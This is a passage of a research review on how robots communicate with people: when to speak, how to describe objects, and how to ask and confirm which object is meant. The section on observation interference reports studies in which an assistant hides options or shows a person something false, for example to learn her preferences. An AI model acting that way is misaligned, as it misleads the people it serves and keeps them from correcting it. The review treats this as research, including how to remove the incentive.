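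The joint experiment also suggests that accuracy in the first study may have fallen partly because the models could no longer see the pictures from earlier rounds, although they could still read what they had said. In the joint experiment, they kept the earlier pictures, with marks showing which choices had been right, and accuracy was high with both prompts.

AI pairs may not adapt their wording to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 models describe tangram figures, then compared how much wording partners shared with how much models from different pairs shared when describing the same figure. Wording overlapped about as much between strangers as between partners. Human partners shared more words than strangers did, and the gap grew over time. The GPT-5 result is compatible with the rising accuracy that Jones and colleagues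 found, because the AI listeners in that study may have learned which figure each description referred to even if the speaker would have used much the same words with anyone.

A robot's listener is a person, but the joint experiment included no people. Jones and colleagues tested their explicit prompt with people. It made the descriptions about as short as human ones and improved accuracy slightly, but pairs of a person and a model were still clearly less accurate than human pairs. This may be partly because people and models interpret the figures differently. Without the prompt, human pairs mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while the models mostly listed shapes and angles. Sometimes a person offered a short name and the model did not adopt it. Prompting only for brevity does not fix that, and a robot might do better if it were instructed to reuse any name the person has used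 successfully.

### Training on where listeners look

Wright and Suhr changed the model by training it instead of prompting it. They first trained one model to predict where a person's eyes would go after each word of a description, using recordings of people listening while looking at photographs. They then used its predictions to reward a second model, the speaker, for its choice of words.

In one version, each word earned a reward for bringing the predicted gaze closer to the object:

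reward = (distance before the word − distance after it) ÷ distance at the start

Suppose the listener's gaze starts 100 pixels from a bowl. If the word "bowl" brings it to 60 pixels away, the reward for that word is 0.4. If "left" then brings the gaze to the bowl, the reward for "left" is 0.6. Adding "white" would get no reward, because the listener is already looking at the right object. A redundant colour word therefore gets a reward only if it comes early enough to guide the search.

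Wright and Suhr tested the descriptions on people, who heard each one and clicked on the object:

| Speaker | Average words | Right object | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 seconds |
| Rewarded for each word that brought the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 seconds |
| Rewarded if the gaze reached the object at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 seconds |
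| Rewarded only when an ordinary AI listener chose correctly | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 seconds |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 seconds |

The first reward made descriptions much shorter without reducing accuracy, while the second improved accuracy but shortened descriptions less. No version matched people on both brevity and accuracy. The most accurate AI speaker was the one rewarded only for the final choice, but its descriptions were even longer than before training.

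This approach avoids the eye-tracking problems that Fang and colleagues had, because the speaker needs gaze predictions only during training. But both partners in these tests saw the same photograph from the same angle. The version with the shortest descriptions relied mostly on position, with phrases like "bottom-left". Li and colleagues advise a robot to avoid such words when its partner is across a table. The simulated listener also saw the whole picture, so the speaker never had to allow for objects hidden from its partner. Covering part of the listener's picture during training would be one way to teach the speaker to do this.

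## Deciding whether a message is worth sending

A robot that has worked out what a person missed, and how to describe it, may still do better to say nothing. Listening takes time and attention, and people may tune out a robot that talks too much. The robot therefore needs to compare what a message would achieve with what it would cost:

value of a message = expected result if the partner hears it − expected result if she does not − cost of speaking

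The result is whatever the team cares about, such as points in a game or minutes saved, and what the team loses by sending a message has to be measured in the same unit.

Suppose a woman wants to make tea. She thinks the kettle is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the study, and she will try the kitchen first because it is nearer. A wasted trip takes her 60 seconds, and each message takes 3 seconds to hear. The robot knows where everything is.

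| What the robot could tell her | Information gain | Time saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 32 drawers holds the batteries | 5 bits | 0 seconds | −3 seconds |
| The kettle is in the kitchen | 1 bit | 0 seconds | −3 seconds |
| The kettle is in the study | 1 bit | 60 seconds | 57 seconds |

The message about the batteries is the most informative, but she does not need batteries, so it does not change what she does. The two messages about the kettle are equally informative, but only one changes where she goes.

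Information gain is a better guide when the person wants to understand what the robot is doing. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) imagine a warehouse worker who meets a robot in a corridor and asks about its plan. Most earlier systems would list the actions in order. Their program estimates which plans the listener thinks are possible, then first mentions actions that are in the real plan but in few of the others. If the worker is considering four equally likely plans and all of them pass through the central corridor, she learns nothing from "I will navigate to the central corridor." If only one of them involves picking up a red circle, she gains 2 bits of information when the robot mentions the circle.

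Ten people read such statements one at a time and tried to pick the robot's goal from three options. With the most informative statements first, 85% of their guesses were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the robot stated it backwards and almost all of it when the robot stated it in order. The participants had nothing else to do, though, so the study does not show whether the statements would have been worth interrupting someone's work.

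### When the robot is unsure what she believes

In the tea example, the robot knew where the woman would look first. Usually it can only estimate this. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that she missed someone carrying the kettle to the study, telling her saves 0.3 × 60 − 3 = 15 seconds on average. If the chance is 5%, the message takes as much time as it saves on average.

The robot may also be unsure what she wants. If there is a 10% chance that she is about to make tea, the expected saving drops to 0.1 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8 seconds, which is less than the time lost to the message, so the robot should wait. If she takes out a teapot and turns towards the kitchen, both probabilities rise and the message becomes worth sending.

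*Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) describes a planner that makes this calculation over many possible beliefs and several steps ahead. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the person believes.

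1. The robot keeps a probability distribution over her possible beliefs about each part of the task.
2. It revises the distribution when it sees where she looks and what she does. The model assumes that she usually picks the action that seems best to her, so if she reaches for the wrong shellfish, she has probably misremembered the recipe.
3. For each message it could send, the robot simulates how her beliefs would change, what she would do next and how the task would go. It averages the results over the beliefs she might hold.
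4. It subtracts a fixed cost equal to 1.5 actions, and speaks if the message still comes out ahead of silence.

Buehler and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately difficult sushi-making game. A person and a robot arm pressed coloured buttons to cut, cook and stack ingredients on a large screen. Each order took about 15 actions and showed only the finished sushi, so the person had to remember six recipes. The robot could display the current recipe or highlight a place where the two were likely to get in each other's way.

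Fourteen people each played once with these messages and once without. Buehler and colleagues counted 587 human errors in 8,515 recorded actions and attributed 481 of them to something the person did not know or wrongly believed. With the messages, people made significantly fewer errors and recovered from false beliefs sooner.

However, one of the researchers triggered the messages by hand, following the same principle, because the planner was too slow. It needed about eight seconds for each step, while people acted every two seconds. Slowing the game down gave players time to think, and they stopped making the errors the researchers wanted to study. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the principle than for the planner. When the team later ran the planner on the recordings, it chose a similar message at about the same moment for 74% of the messages the researcher had sent, and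 it would have sent more messages overall.

Buehler and colleagues also replayed the games without messages to compare different rules for speaking. To prevent the same number of errors, a robot that spoke whenever it detected a false or uncertain belief would have interrupted more often than one that also considered whether the belief mattered. Suggesting the next action after each mistake also did worse. These comparisons assume that the right information would have ended each run of errors, but in the real games it sometimes did not, partly because some participants did not understand what the robot was showing them.

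### Comparing plans instead of results

Simulating the rest of a task for every possible remark is slow. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, use a shortcut. Their robot works out what the person would do given its estimate of her current beliefs, and what she would do if she also knew a particular fact. It then scores the fact by how much the two plans differ:

score = KL(plan after the message ‖ plan before it) − cost

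Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability in the new plan times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

Suppose a person who needs plates is 90% likely to try a cabinet next and 10% likely to try the coffee table. If she heard that the plates were on the coffee table, those figures would swap. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits. If the robot told her that the plates were blue, her plan would stay the same, so the divergence would be zero and the score would be negative. Silence scores zero, so the robot speaks only when some fact scores higher. It scores questions the same way, by how far the answer would change its own plan.

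The shortcut measures how much a plan changes, not how much it improves. A message that sends the person to a different cabinet just as far away scores well but saves her no time.

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together. In their version, the robot and a simulated person worked in separate rooms and could learn about each other's progress only through messages. Cooked food went cold, so the burger and chips had to be ready at about the same time. Teams with GOMA took 46.8 steps on average. Adding one point for each message and a penalty for cold food brought their score to 58.1, where lower is better. Teams with a silent robot scored 65.1, and teams with a robot that announced every finished job and regularly asked for news scored 72.0.

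GOMA was also tested in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the robot and the person had to find objects such as plates and forks. A team using GOMA took 20.1 steps, while a simulated person working alone needed about 56% more. CoELA, a 2023 agent built on a large language model, spoke about three times per task but reported only on its own search. When asked to help find a fork, it would later say that it had found one, but it did not pass on what it had seen of the objects the person was looking for. Another robot mentioned randomly chosen objects that the person did not know about. This helped slightly in simulation because some of the remarks happened to be useful.

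When 12 real people took the simulated person's place, the random remarks were no better than silence, because people stopped paying attention. The participants rated GOMA the most helpful and thought that only GOMA understood their goal. But CoELA inferred goals by the same method, so relevant remarks apparently also show people that the robot knows what they are doing.

Neither test involved a physical robot. In VirtualHome, every object had its own number, such as "cabinet.145", so nobody had to work out which cabinet the robot meant. In a real kitchen, some messages would be worth less because the person would look in the wrong cabinet.

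### When the robot last spoke

Unhelkar, Li and Shah, in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested planned messages with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person made sandwiches while the robot poured juice, and they could not use the same spot at the same time. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or tell the person where to make the next sandwich.

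Their planner, CommPlan, charges more for a message that comes soon after another one. With the settings for this task, the cost is

cost = 15^(1 − t/3)

where t is the number of seconds since the robot last spoke. A second message costs 15 points immediately after the first, 3.9 points after a second and a half, and 1 point from three seconds onwards.

Unhelkar and colleagues compared CommPlan with a silent robot and with one that followed sensible-looking rules, such as asking when it was unsure of her destination and announcing each new job. The results resemble those from Overcooked, and in both studies the robot with fixed rules did worse on average than the one that never spoke:

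| | Silent | Fixed rules | Planned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, total cost (simulated person) | 65.1 | 72.0 | 58.1 |
| Sandwiches and juice, points lost (15 people) | 292.2 | 312.2 | 236.4 |

CommPlan spoke 5.4 times per task and the robot with fixed rules spoke 4.4 times, so the rules probably failed because of what the robot said and when, rather than how often it spoke. CommPlan's advantage in points was statistically significant, but the seven seconds it saved compared with silence were not, and participants' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

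CommPlan made a decision every 0.3 seconds, far faster than Buehler and colleagues' planner, but it had an easier problem. Both partners could see the whole workspace, and the robot only had to guess where the person meant to go next.

### Choosing which picture to send

A message can also be a photograph. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, simulated a robot in a maze and a remote operator who suggested routes using an inaccurate map. At each step, the robot could move or send a picture taken from one of eight angles.

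Their planner, IG-MCTS, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one. The robot earns points for reaching its goals and for the changes it expects the operator to make to the map. If a picture has an 80% chance of leading her to add one wall and a 50% chance of leading her to remove another, the robot earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 points for it. The probabilities come from a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on the map edits of more than 50 people.

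In one case, the operator planned a route past an alley without realizing that it had an opening. The robot stopped there, turned and sent her a picture. It also tended to photograph corners at an angle so that two walls fit in one image.

Ten students used the system. The robot sent roughly a dozen pictures per task, about 2 megabytes, while two comparison systems sent one at every step, totaling 76 to 87 megabytes. The students did about as well with fewer pictures. But the comparison systems never chose what to send, so the study shows only that a few pictures can be enough. Comparing the robot with one that sent a dozen pictures at regular intervals would better test whether choosing which pictures to send matters.

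A more basic flaw is that the scoring rewards any change to the map, even a wrong one. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network correctly predicted that a person would misjudge a distance and draw a wall in the wrong place. The planner would count that mistake as a benefit. Counting only corrections that affect the person's route would bring the score closer to the message's value.

### Whether she acts on it

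A message has no value if the person ignores it. If the robot in the tea example expected the woman to believe it as rarely as people believed the robot that Hellou and colleagues studied (8 times in 50), telling her that the kettle was in the study would be worth 0.16 × 60 − 3 = 6.6 seconds instead of 57.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) built this uncertainty into a planner. In an online task, a person and a robot carried a table out of a room. The robot was better off facing the door, because its sensors could then detect the exit, but the researchers designed the task so that people would prefer to turn the table the other way. The robot separately estimated how likely the person was to give way when it pushed back and how likely she was to follow a spoken command. If both seemed unlikely, the robot gave way, because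 people in earlier pilot studies had lost trust in a robot that would not.

The experiment had 151 participants and three versions of the robot:

| What the robot could do besides turning the table | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than silence or a statement about what the robot knew, and people trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. The statement did not work significantly better than silence, and it may have reduced trust. One participant wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot left out "I think", and 90% switched. That was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and some people still did not believe it.

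Nikolaidis and colleagues describe this as a comparison between telling people how to act and telling them why, but the robot's explanation, "I know the best way," gives no reason that anyone could check. They mention a driving study in which people drove better after messages like "There is an obstacle ahead," which a driver can check by looking. The robot could have said that its sensors needed to face the door, but the experiment did not include that version. People's readiness to obey is also useful only if the robot is right, and a robot that was wrong about the better direction might well have persuaded just as many of them.

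### When hiding something helps the team

Even when two partners want the same outcome and talking is free, the robot should not always share what it knows. A standard theorem shows that free information cannot make the expected result worse for someone making decisions alone, because she can always ignore it. This does not always hold for two partners.

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) consider a robot that can reveal what it knows only through its actions. In one of their experiments, a person and a robot arm build a tower, each adding one block per round. The robot can lift either both large and small blocks or only small ones, and the person does not know which. The team gains 0.5 points when the two choose the same block and loses 0.5 when they do not. Each large block adds 0.1 points.

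This example ignores the blocks' colours and assumes that the person begins with small blocks and the robot can lift large ones. If the robot also keeps to small blocks, the team earns 0.5 points per round and she never finds out what it can do. If it picks a large block in the first round, the team gets −0.4 points. Once she understands, both can choose large blocks and earn 0.7 points per round. Revealing its ability therefore loses the team 0.9 points at first and gains it 0.2 points in every later round. The experiment lasted three rounds, so the net change would be 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 points. Revealing the ability raises the team's total score only if there are at least six rounds, or 12 if she needs two rounds to catch on.

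Sagheb and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where hiding the robot's ability was more often the best choice when the partners worked together only briefly or the person was slow to learn from the robot's actions. They also tested 13 people on the tower and 30 on an online driving task. Teams scored higher with the robot that hid its ability, and people had no clear preference between the two robots. However, the other robot received a bonus for revealing its ability, so it could reveal it even when this lowered the team's score.

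The robot also couldn't talk. If it had said "I can lift the large blocks" at the start, the team could have earned 2.1 points in three rounds instead of 1.5. The argument therefore applies to signals that disrupt the task, not to a quick remark that the person believes.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) look for cases in which a perfectly helpful assistant would hide or distort what a person sees. In their mathematical model, the assistant and the person want the same result, but only the person knows her preferences, and each may see only part of the situation. An action counts as interference if it leaves her with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

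An assistant might do this because it knows something that it cannot say. For example, suppose a person is choosing which version of a piece of software to install from a list. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but it can only remove items from the list. If two of the five versions listed work, a random choice succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, any choice will work. A robot could do something similar by covering every bowl except the one it needs.

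If she knows that the assistant removes the versions that would not work, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Otherwise, she may conclude that the missing versions are unavailable.

The assistant might also want to learn what she likes. If she has to choose between two computers of the same type, the assistant could make one look like a different type, see which she picks, and use that when it chooses for her later. This shows her something false, and the assistant still has a reason to do it even if it can talk to her. She needs a way to tell the assistant what she prefers.

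Finally, people make mistakes, and too much detail can lead to more of them. Emmons and colleagues describe a choice between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary says which setting is better, while the full manual also says by how much. They assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so they make more errors when less is at stake. With β at 1:

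- After reading the summary, she compares an average value of 4 with 0. She chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average.
- After reading the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time if the better setting is worth 1, and almost always if it is worth 7. Her average is 3.86.

The summary does slightly better, but only because of how the model represents human error. Someone who never made mistakes would do equally well with either. Emmons and colleagues did not test this on people.

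Their theorems and examples show what would remove each incentive:

| Why the assistant interferes | What removes the incentive |
|---|---|
| It knows something that it cannot say | A free and reliable way to tell her |
| It wants to learn her preferences | Free and reliable communication in both directions, or a person who deliberately chooses in a way that reveals her preferences |
| More detail leads her to make more mistakes | A person who always makes the best choice |

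Real robots do not fully meet these conditions. Emmons and colleagues point out that speech takes time and that people misunderstand it. Their results also assume that the assistant's goals exactly match the person's. A robot that has misjudged which clamp she needs could hide the right one, and she would have no chance to correct it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should make it clear when they have hidden something and let the user override the decision. At a workbench, the robot could put the clamps it predicts will fit at the front and leave the others where she can see them.

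## How a robot works out and asks which object a person means

When the person is the speaker, she knows the referent and the robot has to find it. Suppose she is standing at a kitchen counter and says "pass me the bottle". A robot can handle the request in four steps:

1. It lists every object that fits her words.
2. It drops the ones she cannot mean from where she stands.
3. It judges how likely each remaining object is from where she is looking and what she is doing.
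4. If one object is likely enough, it picks that object up. If not, it takes a better look or asks her.

An error in the first step is hard to recover from. If the robot lists only one of three bottles, it has no reason to ask which one she means.

### Listing the candidates

In *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 1,249 conversations about photographs. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Can you pass me the drink?", and continues with questions and answers. Annotators marked every object the speaker could still mean after each turn, and the models had to find the same objects.

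| Model | Right object when only one was possible | F1 when several were possible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81.9% | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.0% | 0.649 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 62.2% | 0.542 |

The highest F1 any model achieved was 0.649, while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.94. The model that was best at finding a single object ranked eighth of the 18 at listing several, and it often settled on too few objects after the opening request. Qwen3 VL 4B listed more objects, but its list grew after the third turn, when the answers should have shortened it.

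Inadumi and colleagues then prompted the models to name the type of object, list everything of that type and remove whatever the conversation had ruled out. With this prompt, the largest open models found 4 to 10 percentage points more of the candidate objects, but two of the three small ones found fewer. The photographs showed each scene from one side only, so no model had to account for what the speaker could see.

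### Ruling out objects by where she stands

The robot that Ros and colleagues built in 2010 took into account which objects the person could see. It used a three-dimensional model of the room to draw each object twice from the person's position, once alone and once with everything else in the room. If enough of the object showed in the second drawing, the robot counted it as visible. It also turned the person's modelled head towards the object, so that objects the person could see by glancing to the side counted too.

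In one demonstration, a person said "Give me the bottle" when the robot knew of four. Two were hidden from her, so the robot ruled those out and asked, "Which one: blue or yellow?" Her answer identified the bottle. In another demonstration, she asked for "the box on the table", but two boxes matched. The robot found no attribute that distinguished them, so it asked for more information, and she replied "On your left".

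Ros and colleagues ran the program on two robots but gave no error rates. They entered the objects' colours and shapes by hand, and the robots located the objects using markers attached to them.

Ruling out objects hidden from a person makes sense when she asks for something she can see. But Ros and colleagues also cite a study in which young children understood that an adult looking for an object must mean the one she could not see. "Give me the ball" and "Where is the ball?" can therefore refer to different balls, and a robot that always ruled out hidden objects would answer the second request wrongly.

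### Gaze and the task

If a blue and a yellow bottle remain, the person's gaze may suggest which one she means. Suppose people look at the object they are asking for three times as often as at the other candidate. If she is looking at the blue bottle, Bayes' rule raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.75. If the blue bottle also holds oil and she has just put a pan on the stove, the task alone might make it twice as likely as the yellow one. Together, the two clues give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, provided they are independent.

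Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, measured how much such clues help. Seventeen people wore eye-tracking glasses in a household setting and asked a robot for things in their own words, while an operator steered it by remote control. The researchers then gave recordings of the requests to AI models, which had to work out what each person wanted, where it was and what steps the robot should take. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B, an open model:

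| What the model received | Location right | Steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Words and the robot's view | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| The same and the person's view | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| The same and a mark at the centre of her view | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| The same two views and her measured gaze | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The person's view added 16 points to accuracy on locations, and her gaze added almost 7 more. The mark at the centre of her view made little difference to locations, so the gain from gaze depended on where in the picture she was looking. When the model also received its own interpretations of her earlier requests, its accuracy on the steps rose from 76% to 81%.

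Gaze misled the robot that Fang and colleagues tested, but that robot was the speaker and used its listener's gaze to guess whether the listener had found the right object. A person asking for something already knows which object she means. However, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study attended to the relevant objects while making their requests, so their gaze may have been more informative than in ordinary conversation.

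Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system on a real robot, which completed only 5 of 27 requests. This is weak evidence of how well it understood them. The robot succeeded at 81% of its journeys and, in a separate test, at 68% of picking and placing tasks. If each step works about three times in four, a robot that understood every request would still complete only 42% of three-step requests and 32% of four-step ones.

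### When to ask

A robot that estimates a 0.86 probability that the person means the blue bottle still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. That depends partly on how well calibrated its probabilities are, because an AI model can be confident and wrong.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold using examples with known answers. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to generate four possible actions, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. KnowNo then prompts the model to choose the right option by letter and reads off the probability of each letter.

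KnowNo turns these probabilities into a decision using conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds a set of options designed to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. The robot acts if the set has exactly one option and asks otherwise.

Suppose a designer wants the set to contain the right object 80% of the time and has 19 old requests with known answers. She records the robot's confidence in the right object for each one. The four lowest figures are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30. She uses the fourth lowest, 0.30, as the cutoff, and the robot includes in the set every option to which it gives at least that much confidence.

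This works because, if the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, the robot's confidence in the right object is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions below, between or above the 19 old figures. Four of those positions are below the cutoff, so the right object will be in the set 16 times out of 20. With N old requests and an allowed error rate of ε, the cutoff is the kth lowest figure, where k is ε × (N + 1), rounded down. For a 90% target, ε is 0.1, so the cutoff here is the second-lowest figure, 0.15.

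| Request | Confidence in each option | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bowl" | Plastic 0.48, metal 0.36, glass 0.12, not listed 0.04 | Asks: plastic or metal? | Asks: plastic or metal? |
| "The cup" | White 0.75, blue 0.20, not listed 0.05 | Takes the white cup | Asks: white or blue? |

A stricter target therefore means more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples instead of 19, and labeling the 400 took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They also adjusted the cutoff to be 99% sure of meeting the target with the particular examples they collected.

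The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence is inaccurate. If a model often gives the right option low confidence, the cutoff drops and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to favour the options labelled D and E. In planning tests for kitchen tasks, KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5 but asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. Both models are now very old, and a better one should ask less often.

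The guarantee covers choosing a correct plan but not carrying it out. In an office kitchen, a real robot with a target of 85% chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. Failures in carrying out correct plans lowered the share of tasks it completed to 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's description of the scene is right and that the person answers correctly. It does not apply on a cluttered counter if the robot was calibrated on a tidy one. Because the target is an average, a robot could get many hard requests wrong and still meet it by getting all the easy ones right.

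The most serious problem for a robot with a partial view is that the person may mean an object it has not seen. The option for something not listed lets the language model allow for this, but only if the model detects that an object may be missing.

### Choosing the question

When the robot does ask, it can use information gain to compare questions. Take the table with two red cups, a blue cup, a green cup, a red bowl and three blue bowls, all equally likely:

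| Question | Average information gain |
|---|---|
| "What colour is it?" | 1.41 bits |
| "Is it a cup or a bowl?" | 1 bit |
| "Is it red?" | 0.95 bits |
| "Do you mean this one?" (pointing at any object) | 0.54 bits |

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives the robot at most 1 bit of information, so such a question is usually a poor choice when there are many candidates. When only two are left, the robot can find out which one the person means by pointing at either and asking if it is the right one, without needing a word for it.

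In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, Tellex, Thaker and colleagues made early use of information theory to choose a robot's questions, partly because a robot may perceive much less of the scene than its partner does. In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation*, Yang, Lou and Choi (2022) built a system that chooses between asking about an object's attributes and pointing to an object and asking "do you mean this one?" The system selected the right object in 91% of tests on a real robot.

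People are efficient at working out which object is meant, without doing explicit calculations. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Briggs and colleagues (2021) had 22 people control a virtual robot on a spacecraft and put away tools with invented names, such as "temporal emitter". Participants needed an average of 1.72 questions to find out which tool a name referred to. Half of what they typed was open questions, and only 15% was yes-or-no questions. They asked about colour more than any other attribute, although it varied in only half the tools.

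Gervits and colleagues then simulated a robot that asked about the attribute with the highest entropy. It needed 1.75 questions, while one that chose at random among the attributes it did not yet know needed 2.75. In randomly generated scenes where only three attributes varied, the two robots needed 1.80 and 5.09 questions. Much of this advantage may have come from first finding the smallest set of attributes that distinguished all the objects and ignoring the rest. A version that also did this, but preferred the questions people had asked most often, needed 1.91 questions.

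The simulated partner knew every attribute of every object and never made a mistake, but a real person may want a particular book without remembering how big it is. Terashima and colleagues therefore consider whether the person can answer. Their program asks about the attribute with the highest information gain and, if several tie, the one people remember best. Suppose three books differ in colour, size and cover text. Asking about any of these would gain 1.58 bits, so all three tie.

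Terashima and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people online to find out what people remember about objects. Each person looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Text came first for books, drinks and snacks, so the program would ask about the text on the three books. Colour came first for cups and bins, and shape for soft toys. Size came last for all six types.

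The program was tested on 120 scenes from a university campus. Participants answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions from easiest to answer (1) to hardest (3). All three methods used the same vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| How the model chose its question | Right object identified | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| About one attribute of its own choice | 73.7% | 1.97 |
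| By information gain, with ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The results support giving the model a rule for choosing its question, but not necessarily basing part of that rule on memory. Terashima and colleagues did not test information gain alone, so the survey's contribution is unknown. The wording of the questions also differed. In one example, the model that chose its own attribute asked "Which color book would you like?", while the researchers' program offered a choice of red, orange or white.

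The 88.5% also does not show how well a robot would do in a real home. The test covered only the first question, in scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the object, and it left out objects the model had failed to detect. But a working robot could make up for a poor first question by asking another.

### Looking instead of asking

A robot can avoid asking some questions by moving its camera. If a person asks for the box with an A on top and another object blocks its view of the letter, the robot can look from another angle. But if she asks for "some medicine" and three kinds are in plain view, looking again won't show which one she needs.

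Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, gave a robot arm with a camera near its gripper a choice among looking from a new position, asking and selecting an object. A vision-language model made the choice. They compared this robot with three others in nine scenes:

| Method | Right object | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Selects from the first view | 2 of 9 | 0 |
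| Asks about one guess at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Asks her to choose among what it sees in the first view | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Looks again, and asks if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 |

In the seven scenes where the right object was in view from the start, looking reduced the number of questions but did not improve accuracy, because both robots that only asked questions also found the object. The difference in accuracy came from two scenes where the object was outside the first view. Liu and Yang ran each method only once per scene.

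In one of those scenes, the person wanted a box of digestive tablets that the robot had not seen. A robot with a fixed view asked whether she meant "the black object that is a white medicine box". She said yes, and it selected the wrong box. She may have thought the question was about the tablets she wanted, which were also in a white box.

Looking first can also lead to better questions. When a person asked for medicine without saying which kind, a robot with a fixed view asked whether she meant the object "with a colorful pattern". The robot that could move read the labels and asked about the medicines by name, and she replied that she needed something for stomach problems.

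But looking takes time. The robot needed 16 new views to find the first volume of a book, while the robots that asked needed one question. Liu and Yang do not report how long the views took, but at two seconds each they would take more than half a minute, and most people would probably rather answer a question. A robot could compare looking with asking the same way it decides whether a message is worth sending.

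### When she is not sure where the object is

A person may know which object she wants but only roughly where it is. She may think her umbrella is probably in the office but could be in the meeting room. If the robot asks "Where is it?" and accepts only one place, it loses the rest of what she knows.

*Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where things might be. With sliders, they marked places on a map and gave each one a probability. With painting, they coloured the map more brightly where the object was more likely to be. With ranking, they listed places from most to least likely. Twenty-eight people used all three to help a simulated robot find an umbrella and a colleague's bag.

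| Method | Time taken | Usability (out of 100) | Errors in the order of places | Length of simulated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 152 seconds | 66.6 | 1.06 | 32.3 steps |
| Painting | 141 seconds | 65.4 | 2.74 | 31.3 steps |
| Ranking | 109 seconds | 76.4 | 1.23 | 40.3 steps |

Ranking was significantly faster and easier to use than sliders, and painting produced significantly more ordering errors than either of the other methods. Ranking led to the longest searches on average, but the differences between methods were not significant. Painting may have done well despite its errors because a broad patch of colour also sends the robot to nearby places.

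Porfirio and colleagues told the participants how likely each object was to be in each place, so the study tested how well people could pass on probabilities, not how good their own guesses were.

The planner also made little use of the extra detail from the sliders, because it always went to the most likely place it had not yet searched and so needed only the order. Exact probabilities would matter to a robot that also considered distance. If the umbrella is almost as likely to be in the next room as at the far end of the building, the robot should try the next room first, but it cannot tell from a ranked list how close the two chances are.

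## Confirming that both have the same object in mind

A robot may choose a different object from the one a person meant without her being able to tell. Suppose she is behind a partition, telling the robot how to lay out patterned puzzle pieces. She says "put the pink one in the corner". The robot has three pink pieces, puts one there and answers "placed the pink one". She knows from this answer that the robot acted on her instruction, but not which piece it used, so they may both move on with the wrong one in the corner.

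Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use "grounding" to mean the process by which partners try to establish that they have understood each other. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan explains that speakers need enough evidence that their partners heard what they said and understood it as intended.

The robot's answer is poor evidence that it picked the piece the person meant, because it only echoes her words and would have been the same for any pink piece. If the robot instead says "placed the pink spiral with the white edge", she can compare this description with the piece she had in mind and object if it does not match.

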